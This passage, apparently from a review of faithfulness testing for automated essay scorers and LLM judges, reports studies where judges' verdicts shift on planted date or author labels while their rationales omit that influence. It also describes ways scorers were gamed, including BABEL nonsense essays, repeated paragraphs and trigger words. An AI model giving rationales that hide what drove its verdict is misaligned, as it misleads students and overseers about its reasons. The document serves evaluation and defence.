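The models are also far from being usable scorers. The median correlation between their scores and the raters' was .41, and no model reached .80. Huang and colleagues found much the same result among the seven models that agreed best with the raters, but those models are also small and untuned, and every response came from one test. Larger models, or models trained on scored essays, might distinguish the criteria more clearly.

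Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, offer some evidence on what tuning changes. They studied Themis and Prometheus, two LLM judges that developers had trained to rate texts, while they rated news summaries from 1 to 5. They put an error into a summary, then restored the activations from the error-free version at one place in the network and measured how much of the original rating came back:

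$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{restored} - \text{damaged}}{\text{clean} - \text{damaged}}$$

If the clean summary gets a 4, the damaged one a 2, and the restored one a 3, the effect is 0.5. In both judges, information about the error reached the end of the text around the middle layers, and later layers turned it into a rating. The rating became readable at layer 26 of 32 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. An untuned Llama model of the type Themis was built from showed a similar pattern, with the rating appearing at layer 28.

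Tuning thus seems to adjust mechanisms the base model already has, which makes results from base models more relevant to trained judges than they might appear. Vasava and Jiang traced where information about an error travels, but they did not test whether a judge's assessment of one criterion can change without changing the others. They also kept only the summaries whose rating changed when they added the error, so their results describe only errors that affected the rating.

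If the criteria really do share one control, the model may be wrongly merging judgments that the rubric keeps apart, or it may have learned the pattern from people, whose marks for different criteria also tend to rise and fall together because of halo. Huang and colleagues could not tell which, because they had only overall scores from the raters. That would take human marks for each criterion, like the trained-rater baselines that *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses to measure halo in LLM scoring. A developer could try to correct a fault in the model, but a scorer that has learned halo from its training marks needs better marks, perhaps from different raters for different criteria.

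### Two scores or one

Anyone who reports separate grammar and vocabulary scores may be reporting one judgment under two names. In addition to the steering evidence, Hemenway and Wolfe's separately trained scorers shared most of their leading features, and Bannò and colleagues found that language models' overall scores sometimes matched human scores for a criterion better than the models' own scores for that criterion did.

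A tester can check a particular program without looking inside it. The tester makes two altered copies of each response, one with worse grammar and one with poorer vocabulary, and records how both scores change. The table shows invented average results for two programs.

| Program | Change to the response | Grammar score | Vocabulary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Worse grammar | −0.8 | −0.1 |
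| | Poorer vocabulary | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| **Second** | Worse grammar | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| | Poorer vocabulary | −0.6 | −0.7 |

In the first program, each score responds mainly to its own criterion, so "your vocabulary lowered this score" can be a faithful reason. In the second, bad grammar lowers the vocabulary score as much as poor vocabulary does. The two scores might still agree well with raters' marks, but the student couldn't tell from them which skill to practise. The altered copies need careful checking, because a misspelled word can also look like a poor word choice, which would make a good program look like a bad one. If the second pattern remains after that check, the developer should report a single score for language.

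## Testing rationales written by language models

When a language model writes its own rationale, a tester has no table of weights to compare it with. Suppose a model in effect scores essays by length, and writes "the ideas are well developed" under long essays and "the ideas are thin" under short ones. Longer essays often develop their ideas further, so most of these rationales would describe the essays accurately, even though none would give the real reason for the score. A useful test has to detect this kind of scorer, which the easiest tests to run fail to do.

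### Ratings, resemblance and tone

Teachers who rated language models' rationales would probably find them convincing, and might well write similar comments on the same essays. In their study of student emails in Chinese, Hua and colleagues concluded that LLMs' reasons were closer to the human rater's when the scores matched, but the average similarity they reported was about as high when the scores differed by a point.

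Their measure of similarity may also hide disagreements. Before comparing the texts, they deleted common words using a standard list that includes "not", so "addresses the question" and "does not address the question" would become nearly identical. They also deleted all Chinese characters, including any in phrases quoted from a student's email.

Another check compares the tone of the rationale with the score. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) asked six GPT and Llama models to score about 5,300 essays and explain each score, then looked for praise and criticism of traits such as grammar. Essays that received more praise tended to receive higher scores. The length scorer would also pass this check, since it praises the essays it scores highly.

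In the same study, the models gave higher scores than human raters did to short or underdeveloped essays, and lower scores to longer essays with minor grammar or spelling errors. The models may penalize small errors more than raters do. But Rangel and Davalos found that LLM scores cluster in the middle of the scale, and this alone could produce much of the pattern, because raters tend to give short essays low scores and long essays high ones.

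A model can also write a rationale that fits a score it had no part in choosing. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) gave the model Llama 3.1 essays with the raters' scores and asked it to justify each score in one sentence. One essay had received 2 out of 6 for organization, and Llama wrote that the essay lacked a logical structure and jumped abruptly from a general remark to a personal experience.

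A smaller model then learned from these examples to produce a score followed by a rationale. It is instructed to assign the score "based on the generated rationale", although it produces the score first. The rationale therefore imitates Llama's justification of a rater's decision. Training on rationales made the smaller model's scores more accurate, so the two tasks probably use some of the same information, but the improvement doesn't show that any particular sentence in a rationale explains a particular score.

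### Guessing the score from the rationale

Chu, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe their test in *Rationale Behind Essay Scores* as a measure of faithfulness. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model wrote rationales for school essays, one for each trait in the rubric. The researchers then trained five smaller models to predict the raters' scores from the rationales alone. Most of these models reached over 80% of the agreement with raters that they had reached using the essays. Pegasus reached only about 40% with GPT-3.5's rationales and 50% with Llama's.

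The test shows that the rationales contain information about essay quality. The length scorer's rationales would do extremely well on it, because "well developed" always accompanies a high score and "thin" a low one, and so would rationales that only repeated the score. Chu and colleagues also used the raters' scores, not scores from GPT-3.5 or Llama, so the test could not show why either model would have given a score.

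In Chu and colleagues' complete system, the smaller model receives both the essay and the rationales, so the rationales can influence its score. When they retrained the model without the rationale for one trait, agreement on that trait generally fell. To find out whether a rationale affected a particular essay's score, a tester could replace the rationale with one written for a much weaker essay. If the score stayed the same, the original rationale had probably contributed little.

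### Deleting the cited sentences

A deletion test removes the parts of a response that an explanation identifies as important, then scores what is left. The score should change more than when the tester removes other parts of the same length. Without that comparison, a scorer that judged only length would pass, because deleting any passage lowers its score.

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, applied this test to transcripts of elementary school mathematics lessons. An expert had rated the quality of feedback to students in each 15-minute segment from 1 to 7. The researchers trained eight BERT-family scorers on 4,775 segments, then tested them and nine general-purpose LLMs on another 1,230. For the trained scorers, they used SHAP values to find the ten sentences that most influenced each score. They asked the LLMs to list the ten most influential sentences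 themselves.

The two methods rarely selected the same sentences. Their average Jaccard index, the number of shared sentences divided by the number of distinct sentences across both lists, was .085. Two lists of ten sentences have an index of .05 if they share one and .11 if they share two. Two random lists of ten from a 100-sentence segment would share one sentence on average.

Some of the sentences with high SHAP values, such as "635." and "1, 2, 3.", look strange as evidence of good or bad feedback. The LLMs' choices included "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side." A teacher would find that more convincing, but "635." could still be the faithful explanation of the score if the scorer was poor.

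Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP explanations are substantially more faithful than LLM rationales, but the trained scorers had learned very little. The best of them, DeBERTa large, had an average error of .96 points, the same as giving every segment one constant score. Its squared error was only 3% lower than the constant score's, and four of the eight trained scorers had a higher squared error than the constant score. A teacher would learn almost nothing about teaching from even a perfectly faithful explanation of such scores. The LLMs' scores were even less accurate.

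The measure of influence also has a weakness. The researchers deleted the ten sentences one at a time, recorded each change in the score and averaged the changes. If $f_0$ is the original score and $f_i$ is the score after $i$ deletions, the average is

$$\frac{(f_0-f_1)+(f_1-f_2)+\dots+(f_9-f_{10})}{10}=\frac{f_0-f_{10}}{10}$$

The scores in between cancel out, so the average is the total change divided by ten. If deleting one sentence lowers the score by 0.3 and deleting the next raises it by 0.3, together they add nothing to the average, even though both mattered. Increases and decreases in different transcripts cancel out in the same way.

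On this measure, Qwen3 235B, an LLM, showed the largest effect from its own list, with an average change of .0388 per deletion. The highest of the trained scorers was BERT large, at .0329. The average was .018 across all eight trained scorers and .017 across the nine LLMs.

The same data contain a better argument for SHAP. The LLMs' scores varied much more between transcripts than the trained scorers' did, so a change of a third of a point means less for an LLM. The table gives the total change for the six models that the researchers also tested with random deletions. A positive number means the score fell.

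| Scorer | Source of the list | Change after deleting the listed sentences | Change after deleting random sentences | First change, in standard deviations of the scorer's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | .33 | .08 | .80 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | .22 | .08 | .78 |
| DeBERTa large | SHAP | .05 | −.06 | .31 |
| Qwen3 235B | The LLM | .39 | −.04 | .34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The LLM | .17 | −.08 | .11 |
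| Mistral Small | The LLM | .03 | .02 | .04 |

The deletions changed the eight trained scorers' scores by an average of .60 standard deviations and the nine LLMs' scores by only .17, measured against the spread of each model's own scores. This supports SHAP, except for the most accurate scorer, DeBERTa large. Random deletions raised its scores slightly more than deleting the SHAP sentences lowered them.

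Testing both kinds of list on the same scorer is fairer. When Bueno and colleagues deleted the LLMs' sentences, the trained scorers' results changed much less than when they deleted the SHAP sentences. However, SHAP values come from hiding parts of the input, which is close to the deletion test itself, whereas the LLMs chose their sentences without access to the trained scorers.

In a request separate from scoring, the researchers gave each LLM a transcript and a score, described the score as an expert's, and asked which sentences had most influenced it. The results therefore show how well an LLM can guess the evidence for someone else's score, not how well it can explain its own. To test an LLM's account of its own score, a tester should request the score and the sentences together, delete those sentences, and compare the change in score with the change from deleting random sentences from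 the same response.

### Planting a cue

A rationale can also be unfaithful by leaving out something that influenced the verdict. To check for this, a tester can add an irrelevant detail to the prompt and see whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the detail.

Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023 on models that reason step by step. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports their finding that a model pushed towards an answer would justify it without revealing the influence. Marioriyad and colleagues then tested two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with false labels about when a text was written or who wrote it. The labels shifted the verdicts, but no rationale mentioned them.

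*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, choosing the better text in each pair and briefly giving a reason. For example, the researchers would label the first text as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950, then swap the labels and ask again.

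They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. Their tables actually report a net difference:

$$\text{shift} = \%\text{ choosing text 1 when it has label A} - \%\text{ choosing text 1 when it has label B}$$

In the 2025 study, GPT-4o chose the first factual answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and in 42% when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 points. So at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, and more if some changed in the opposite direction. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label.

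The table shows results for stories with two kinds of label, the date of writing and whether the author was educated. Positive shifts favour the newer text or the educated author.

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: acknowledged | Education: shift | Education: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
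| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Swapping the dates changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts, and none of its rationales mentioned a date. The stories were the same both times, so their qualities cannot explain the changes.

Some judges mentioned the date more often in their rationales for factual answers. Qwen3 mentioned it in 57% of its rationales and still shifted by 32 points. Gemma mentioned it in 46% and shifted by 37. The date may even be a fair consideration for a factual question, since an answer from 1950 could be out of date. If a rationale cites the date, the reader can at least object to its use.

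The acknowledgment rate is a limited measure of faithfulness. It covers all the rationales, so it doesn't show whether the judge mentioned the date when the date changed the verdict. A rate calculated only for those cases would be more informative. Mentioning a label also doesn't prove that the label affected the verdict. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, but swapping those labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points.

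### Which shifts exceed chance

Even a meaningless change in a prompt can tip a close decision, so some verdicts will change whether or not the judge has a preference about the labels. Suppose that $a$ verdicts change in favour of a label and $b$ change against it. With 100 pairs, the shift in points is $a-b$. If the judge had no preference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the shift would exceed the usual 5% limit for chance only if

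$$|a-b| > 1.96\sqrt{a+b}$$

The tables give $a-b$ but not the total number of changes, $a+b$. That total is at most 100, so the limit is at most 19.6, and any shift above about 20 points exceeds chance. If all the changes go in the same direction, six are enough, because six coin tosses all match only about 3% of the time. A shift of five points or fewer is never enough.

By this standard, the date labels clearly affected Gemma, Qwen3 and Claude on the stories, and the education labels affected those three and Llama. Whether the other results exceed chance depends on the missing totals. GPT-4o's date shift of 16 does so if at most 66 verdicts changed, which seems likely, while Gemini's shift of 9 does so only if at most 21 changed. The study made about 70 such comparisons, of which three or four would pass a 5% test by luck.

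Marioriyad and colleagues report that judges consistently prefer texts labelled as human-written to those labelled as LLM-written, and prefer both to texts labelled as coming from an unknown source. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the shifts in favour of "LLM" over "unknown" were only 2 to 4 points. None of these shifts is large enough to count as evidence by itself, and such small effects should be treated more cautiously than they are.

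Swapping labels can also miss a large effect. In the 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first story 79% of the time when its source was "unknown" and the second story's label was "human", but only 53% of the time when the second label was "LLM". A judge that preferred human stories to LLM stories should have chosen the first story more often when the second was labelled "LLM". The swap figures for those labels are only 6 and 5 points, so they don't reveal this 26-point difference. Results without labels would help explain it.

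### Rationales that change when the verdict doesn't

A label can also change a rationale without changing the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open models for both faults by having them compare two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little real difference between them. The models saw the summaries without labels, with labels naming the type of system that wrote them, with those labels reversed, or with a credible but meaningless badge. In a fifth condition, the researchers replaced reversed labels with the correct ones after the model had decided.

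When the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral's rationales still used language that fitted the label, as did 25% to 35% of Llama's. The other three models had rates of 10% or less. Such a rationale can give a false reason even when the label did not affect the decision.

The paper also reports that rationales changed by .75 to .81 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the verdict stayed the same. These figures are hard to believe, because under the paper's formula two unrelated texts would differ by about .5, and two comments on the same summaries should differ by much less. The figures may instead be the share of rationales that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines.

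Tapwal and colleagues propose making the judge collect its evidence first. It writes notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, scores the summaries using only those notes, and then gives its verdict. When judges were given the correct labels, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with an ordinary prompt, compared with 5% to 22% when the evidence was fixed in advance.

Part of this improvement may come from ties. Without labels, the judges rated 82% to 94% of the pairs as ties under the new procedure and almost none under the ordinary prompt. A tie was the right answer for most of these pairs, but labels would also have no effect on a judge that rated every pair a tie. The procedure therefore needs a test on responses that differ in quality.

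Naming the criteria in the prompt gave much less protection than fixing the evidence in advance. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency moved 9% to 14% of their verdicts towards it. Judges given the ordinary prompt moved 4% to 11%, and those whose evidence was fixed in advance moved 2% or less. Tapwal and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, the results give developers little reason to assume that adding a rubric to the prompt will make the rationales faithful.

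### Predicting the next answer

The strongest evidence that models' explanations are faithful comes from a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reason in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer a similar question.

Researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most of the cases were short profiles with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient with a certain age, type of chest pain and blood pressure has heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. The researchers then took a case that differed from the first in at most two features, and had five other models predict how that model would answer it. Each of the five made one prediction without seeing the explanation and another after seeing it.

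The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, they have gained 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%. Every model's explanations helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. This share also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

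Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors answered wrongly after reading the explanation. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

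An explanation can be useful without describing how the model decided. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes provided 28% to 33% of the possible improvement, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes, written by models that had only the case and the answer, still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

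The same could be true of essay scoring, where comments from a separate tool might help students predict their scores almost as well as the scorer's own rationale would.

### How a rationale can pass one test and fail another

The models' ages do not fully explain the conflict between these results. Most of the judges whose rationales left out the influence of labels are older than the models in the prediction test, but Gemma 3 27B was in both tests. Its explanations provided 35% of the possible improvement in predictions, one of the better results. In the test with story labels, its verdicts shifted by 31 points when the dates were swapped, and none of its rationales mentioned a date.

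Both results can be right because the tests measure different influences. Suppose a model raises an essay's score for good evidence, lowers it for grammar errors, and adds a point if the prompt mentions that the writer is in an advanced class. Its rationale is "strong evidence, few errors". From this, a reader could correctly predict that removing the evidence would lower the score, so the rationale passes a prediction test that changes the evidence. It fails a cue test because it gives the reader no reason to expect a lower score when the mention of the class is removed.

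Mayne and colleagues point out that a cue test works only on a model that the cue can influence. As models learn to ignore irrelevant labels, the test finds fewer problems, but it provides no evidence about whether their rationales are faithful in other respects. For example, the length scorer would pass a test that used a date label because it would ignore the label completely.

The prediction test has not yet shown much about essays. A patient's profile has a short list of features that the model's explanation can name, but an essay has no such list, and "weak organization" could describe many different faults. The study's newest models were from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and developers have since released others. Among the proprietary models, size had no clear relationship with how helpful the explanations were, so a school cannot assume that a newer or larger model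 will give more faithful ones.

A tester could adapt the method by showing readers an essay, its score and two revisions. One revision adds a paragraph that repeats earlier points, and the other improves the supporting examples without changing the length. Half of the readers also see the rationale, and all the readers predict which revision will score higher. If the length scorer's rationale is "the ideas are thin", readers who trust the rationale will choose the revision with better examples. But the scorer will give the repetitive revision the higher score, so the readers who saw the rationale will probably predict less accurately than those who didn't.

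## What gaming reveals about the features that count

A trick that works on a scoring program is evidence about the reasons for its scores. If a nonsense essay receives a 6 out of 6, a comment praising its argument must be false, because it has none. This proves less about ordinary essays, because the program might give some credit for a good argument but still award a 6 without one if the essay scores high enough on other features. To find out whether the argument counts at all, a tester has to damage the argument in a genuine essay and see whether the score falls.

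### Essays written to fool e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited 27 people, including linguists, students and ETS's own writing specialists, to mislead an early version of e-rater. These writers produced 63 essays on four GRE topics, some meant to score higher than they deserved and some meant to score lower. They had a description of how e-rater worked, including cue words it looked for. Two trained raters then scored each essay from 1 to 6 without knowing whether its writer had tried to raise or lower e-rater's score.

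Of the 30 essays that writers expected e-rater to overrate, 26 received a higher score from e-rater than the raters' average. In six, the gap was only half a point, which can arise whenever the two raters differ by a point. The other 20 had gaps of at least a point, including three with gaps of three points or more. Lowering the score was harder, and only 10 of 24 attempts worked.

The widest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs several times, or repeated one paragraph with a new first sentence, a few different key words and the remaining sentences reordered. According to the NCTE, a US association of English teachers, some essays with repeated paragraphs received a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from the raters. "Your ideas are well developed" would have been a false explanation of those 6s, because the repetition added length but no ideas. Other writers succeeded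 with faulty logic or rambling, as long as they used relevant words and complex sentences.

On these essays, e-rater's scores correlated only .42 and .37 with those of the two raters, whose scores correlated .82 with each other. A program that agrees with raters on ordinary essays may therefore agree less with them on essays written to target the features it measures. In a 2014 summary, also called *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues reported that ETS's later versions of e-rater flag essays that use the repetition trick and send them straight to human raters.

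### High scores for nonsense

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, and three undergraduates built a program called BABEL that writes nonsense essays. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, says the work took four weeks and they based the program largely on the features Attali and Burstein had published. A user enters up to three keywords, and BABEL produces paragraphs full of long, rare words. One essay contains the sentence "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind."

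Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. He lengthened some of them by having BABEL write two essays from the same keywords and then mixing their paragraphs at random. Praise for the organization of these combined essays would be unfounded, because their paragraphs were in random order.

Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, which Perelman presents as evidence that length matters. That evidence is incomplete without the lengths of the other 22 essays, most of which may also have been long. Better support comes from the definitions of e-rater's organization and development features, which together largely reproduce an essay's length.

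A nonsense essay that got a 6 from e-rater would probably not have kept that score on the live GRE. Under the ETS rules that Perelman quotes, at least one trained human rater scored every essay, and ETS averaged that score with e-rater's only if the two closely agreed. If they didn't, as with a 1 from the rater and a 6 from e-rater, a second person scored the essay and ETS used the average of the two human scores.

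This rule protects the reported score better than it protects an explanation of that score. Suppose a rater gives an essay a 4 mainly for its reasoning, and e-rater gives it a 4 mainly for its length and vocabulary. The candidate receives a 4, but "sound reasoning" explains only the rater's score.

### What ETS's filter detects

ETS researchers also built a filter for BABEL essays, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated more than 106,000 of these essays on 100 topics from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version with a new coherence feature gave many of them somewhat lower scores. The scores did not change on one task, which asked candidates to compare two sources.

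The filter uses the same features as e-rater's scoring formula. In a test, it separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 genuine ones without error. Cahill and colleagues then ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests to see how often it would flag genuine candidates. They report 76 flagged essays in their abstract, but the detailed counts in the paper add up to 90, or about one essay in 4,800. Human raters had given only one of the flagged essays a score above 1.

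The filter worked so well because BABEL essays are so unlike students' essays. On one vocabulary feature, the two sets of values did not overlap. E-rater still gave the BABEL essays high scores because its formula combines feature values without checking whether a student would ever produce them.

Perelman objects that no candidate could run BABEL during a test, so the filter solves a problem that does not exist. Candidates can still pad their essays and memorize rare words, and he expects the filter to miss both tactics. Cahill and colleagues agree that candidates are unlikely to write such extreme nonsense, but add that an essay with only a little nonsense might not fool e-rater. They cite an ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman replies that 5% of a 200-word essay is only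 ten words. The experiment did not test essays padded throughout with memorized phrases.

The filter only decides which essays e-rater should not score. An essay that passes still gets its score from the same formula, so an explanation that praises its argument has no more basis than it had without the filter.

Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure, which averages how closely each pair of content words in an essay is related in meaning. On four of the five tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only as cohesive as the least cohesive genuine ones. On the other, which had two sources, the BABEL and genuine essays overlapped considerably. If ETS added a measure like this to the scoring formula, a comment such as "your ideas do not connect" would have at least some basis in the score.

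### Scores that stay put and scores that jump

Such tricks reveal two faults. Researchers call a scorer overstable if its score hardly changes when someone destroys the meaning of an essay, and oversensitive if its score changes a lot after a small edit that should hardly matter. One scorer can have both faults.

In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested four neural scorers and one built from measured features for overstability, meaning scores that change too little when an essay is altered. They altered up to a quarter of each essay by deleting sentences, shuffling them, or adding material such as song lyrics, false statements and extracts from political speeches. Depending on the change, the programs' scores rose by up to about one point or fell by up to about two on a ten-point scale. Unrelated additions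 raised scores on average. The 200 people who scored altered essays took off about three or four points.

The comparison with human raters is somewhat biased against the programs. The raters knew the original score when they scored the altered version, which probably encouraged them to look for ways the changes had made the essay worse. Raters who saw only the altered essay might have taken off fewer points, but they would be very unlikely to have given extra points for song lyrics. The programs' scores rose when unrelated text was added, which suggests that they gave higher scores to longer essays.

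Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, looked for the causes in three neural scorers, using essays by US high school students on eight topics. All three agreed well with human raters (average QWK between .74 and .78). Shuffling the sentences changed the scores by only 10%, 2% and 3%, and almost half of the scores that changed went up. If one of these scores had come with the comment "poorly organized", putting the sentences in a better order would have been about as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

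The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to the score, then deleted the words that contributed least. A scorer based on BERT kept at least 95% of its agreement with raters when a quarter of the words were deleted. Another scorer, which compares each essay with stored examples for each grade, changed its scores by less than 1% when 40% were deleted. In an earlier experiment, deleting a similar number of words without selecting them this way lowered the same scorer's results by 20%. These scorers respond to the words of an essay, but a minority of the words accounts for most of the score, and word order hardly matters.

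To test for oversensitivity, Singla and colleagues searched for short strings of words that would change the score of any essay on a topic. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised one scorer's scores for every essay on one topic, by an average of half the scale. They report that three added words can change about 99% of scores, but in their detailed results, three words raised between 41% and 100% of scores, depending on the scorer and the topic.

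Many of the effective words had appeared in only a few training essays, and most of those essays had the same score. On a topic scored from 0 to 3, for example, "homesickness" was associated with a 3 and "grass" with a 0. A student whose score rose because of "homesickness" might be told "good choice of vocabulary". That sounds reasonable, but it credits the student with a skill when the word raised the score because of a coincidence in the training essays.

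Here a more faithful explanation exposed the fault. Its estimates of each word's contribution gave the added words about three times as much credit as the words of a normal essay. A detector using only these estimates correctly classified 94.3% of essays as altered or unaltered, in tests where half the essays had added words. Developers can use explanations this way even if students never see them.

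A trick that works on one scorer may work for a different reason on another, or not at all. Perelman attributed BABEL's success partly to rare words, but words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the neural scorers' scores. Still, a BABEL essay that Kabra and colleagues gave to their five scorers received 19, 41, 44, 53 and 53 on a scale from 0 to 60.

### Whether LLM judges notice a change in meaning

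Most tests of LLM judges change something irrelevant, such as a label with the author's name, and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that always gives the same verdict would pass all of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two things about each judge:

$$S = \frac{\text{harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged}}{\text{all harmless edits}}$$

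$$R = \frac{\text{meaningful edits that change the verdict}}{\text{all meaningful edits}}$$

A harmless edit preserves the construct, and a meaningful edit changes it. $S$ is the share of harmless edits that leave a judge's verdict the same, and $R$ is the share of meaningful edits that change the verdict. A valid judge needs a high $S$ and a high $R$. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1. For essay scorers, a low $R$ is called overstability and a low $S$ is called oversensitivity.

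The study, from August 2026, asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. For example, "the method improves performance in all regions" goes too far if the evidence supports only "the method may improve performance in this region". Three people compared the original and edited sentences without knowing which was which. An edit counted as harmless or meaningful only if most of them agreed that it had the intended effect. The judges graded the claims, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left its verdict unchanged.

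On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of meaningful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of meaningful edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, after 9.3%. The table shows how often each kind of edit changed the verdict, averaged over the seven judges.

| Edit | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
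| Different formatting | Harmless | 2.9% |
| More or less formal wording | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Different order of clauses | Harmless | 8.4% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | Meaningful | 21.0% |
| Adding an intensifier such as "substantially" | Meaningful | 23.5% |
| Widening the population | Meaningful | 29.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general truth | Meaningful | 35.8% |
| Removing a condition | Meaningful | 37.9% |
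| Extending the claim to another field | Meaningful | 44.5% |
| Changing "some" to "all" | Meaningful | 44.5% |

The judges responded to meaning, since meaningful edits changed their verdicts almost six times as often as harmless ones. But they missed most of the meaningful edits. A looser cut-off would have caught more of them but also produced more false alarms. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. The study did not test student essays, but its method would be easy to apply to them. If a rubric rewards careful claims, a tester could remove the hedges from an essay and check whether both the score and the comment "claims are well supported" change.

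Chen and colleagues also tested the labels that developers use to check judges. These labels, from public collections of paired answers, mark which answer in each pair is better. A simple program that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper gives this range for five collections but has paired results for only four, because the fifth contains ratings of single answers.

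The highest figure, 67.4%, was for a collection of human votes. Either people prefer certain surface features or better answers tend to have them, and the study cannot separate these explanations. To remove the advantage of length, one collection was designed so that the better answer would never be the longer one. In the released data, choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time, so being shorter had become a clue to the better answer.

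A judge that matched two-thirds of such labels might therefore be relying on form alone, even if its rationales mentioned accuracy and depth. Nagl notes in an October 2026 review that text inside a response can also influence an LLM judge.

### Whether to tell candidates what counts

Candidates can learn which features to inflate from an accurate explanation of a weak scorer. Suppose a scorer relies on length, and its developer truthfully tells a student that a 250-word essay was too short for a 4. The student can paste in 200 words from earlier paragraphs and get the 4. A vaguer comment about developing ideas might prevent this, but it would misstate the reason for the score.

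The case for keeping features secret starts from the fact that a feature such as length predicts quality only while most students are not writing to maximize it. Once some candidates pad their essays, length predicts quality less well, and those who wrote in good faith lose ground to those who padded. Perelman's group built BABEL from published features, and the writers who misled e-rater in 2001 had a description of the system. That study, by Powers and colleagues, had no comparison group without the description, so nobody knows how much it helped, but it can hardly have made the task harder.

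It would also be hard to explain scores fully on a practice site while keeping the real test's scoring secret, even though a student who only wants to improve gains nothing by fooling a practice program. ETS's practice site used e-rater, and Perelman obtained the BABEL scores there.

The case for disclosing what e-rater rewards rests partly on fairness. Perelman argues that test-preparation companies already know, so secrecy mainly disadvantages candidates who cannot afford their courses. ETS told GRE candidates that scoring emphasized critical thinking and analytical writing more than grammar and mechanics. Perelman calls this misinformation, because e-rater provided half of the final score. That slightly overstates the problem, since e-rater's score counted only when it was close to the score of a human rater, who could judge the reasoning. But within the allowed difference between the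 two scores, a coached candidate could still gain from features that the ETS statement did not mention.

Disclosure also helps outsiders find faults. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that developers will not think of everything and depend partly on the writing community to identify weaknesses. An executive at Pearson, another large testing company, refused to let Perelman test BABEL on its scoring engine because Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work". ETS has described its BABEL filter publicly, in the 2018 article and in a patent of the same title that Cahill, Chodorow and Flor received in December 2023, so some defences can evidently be published.

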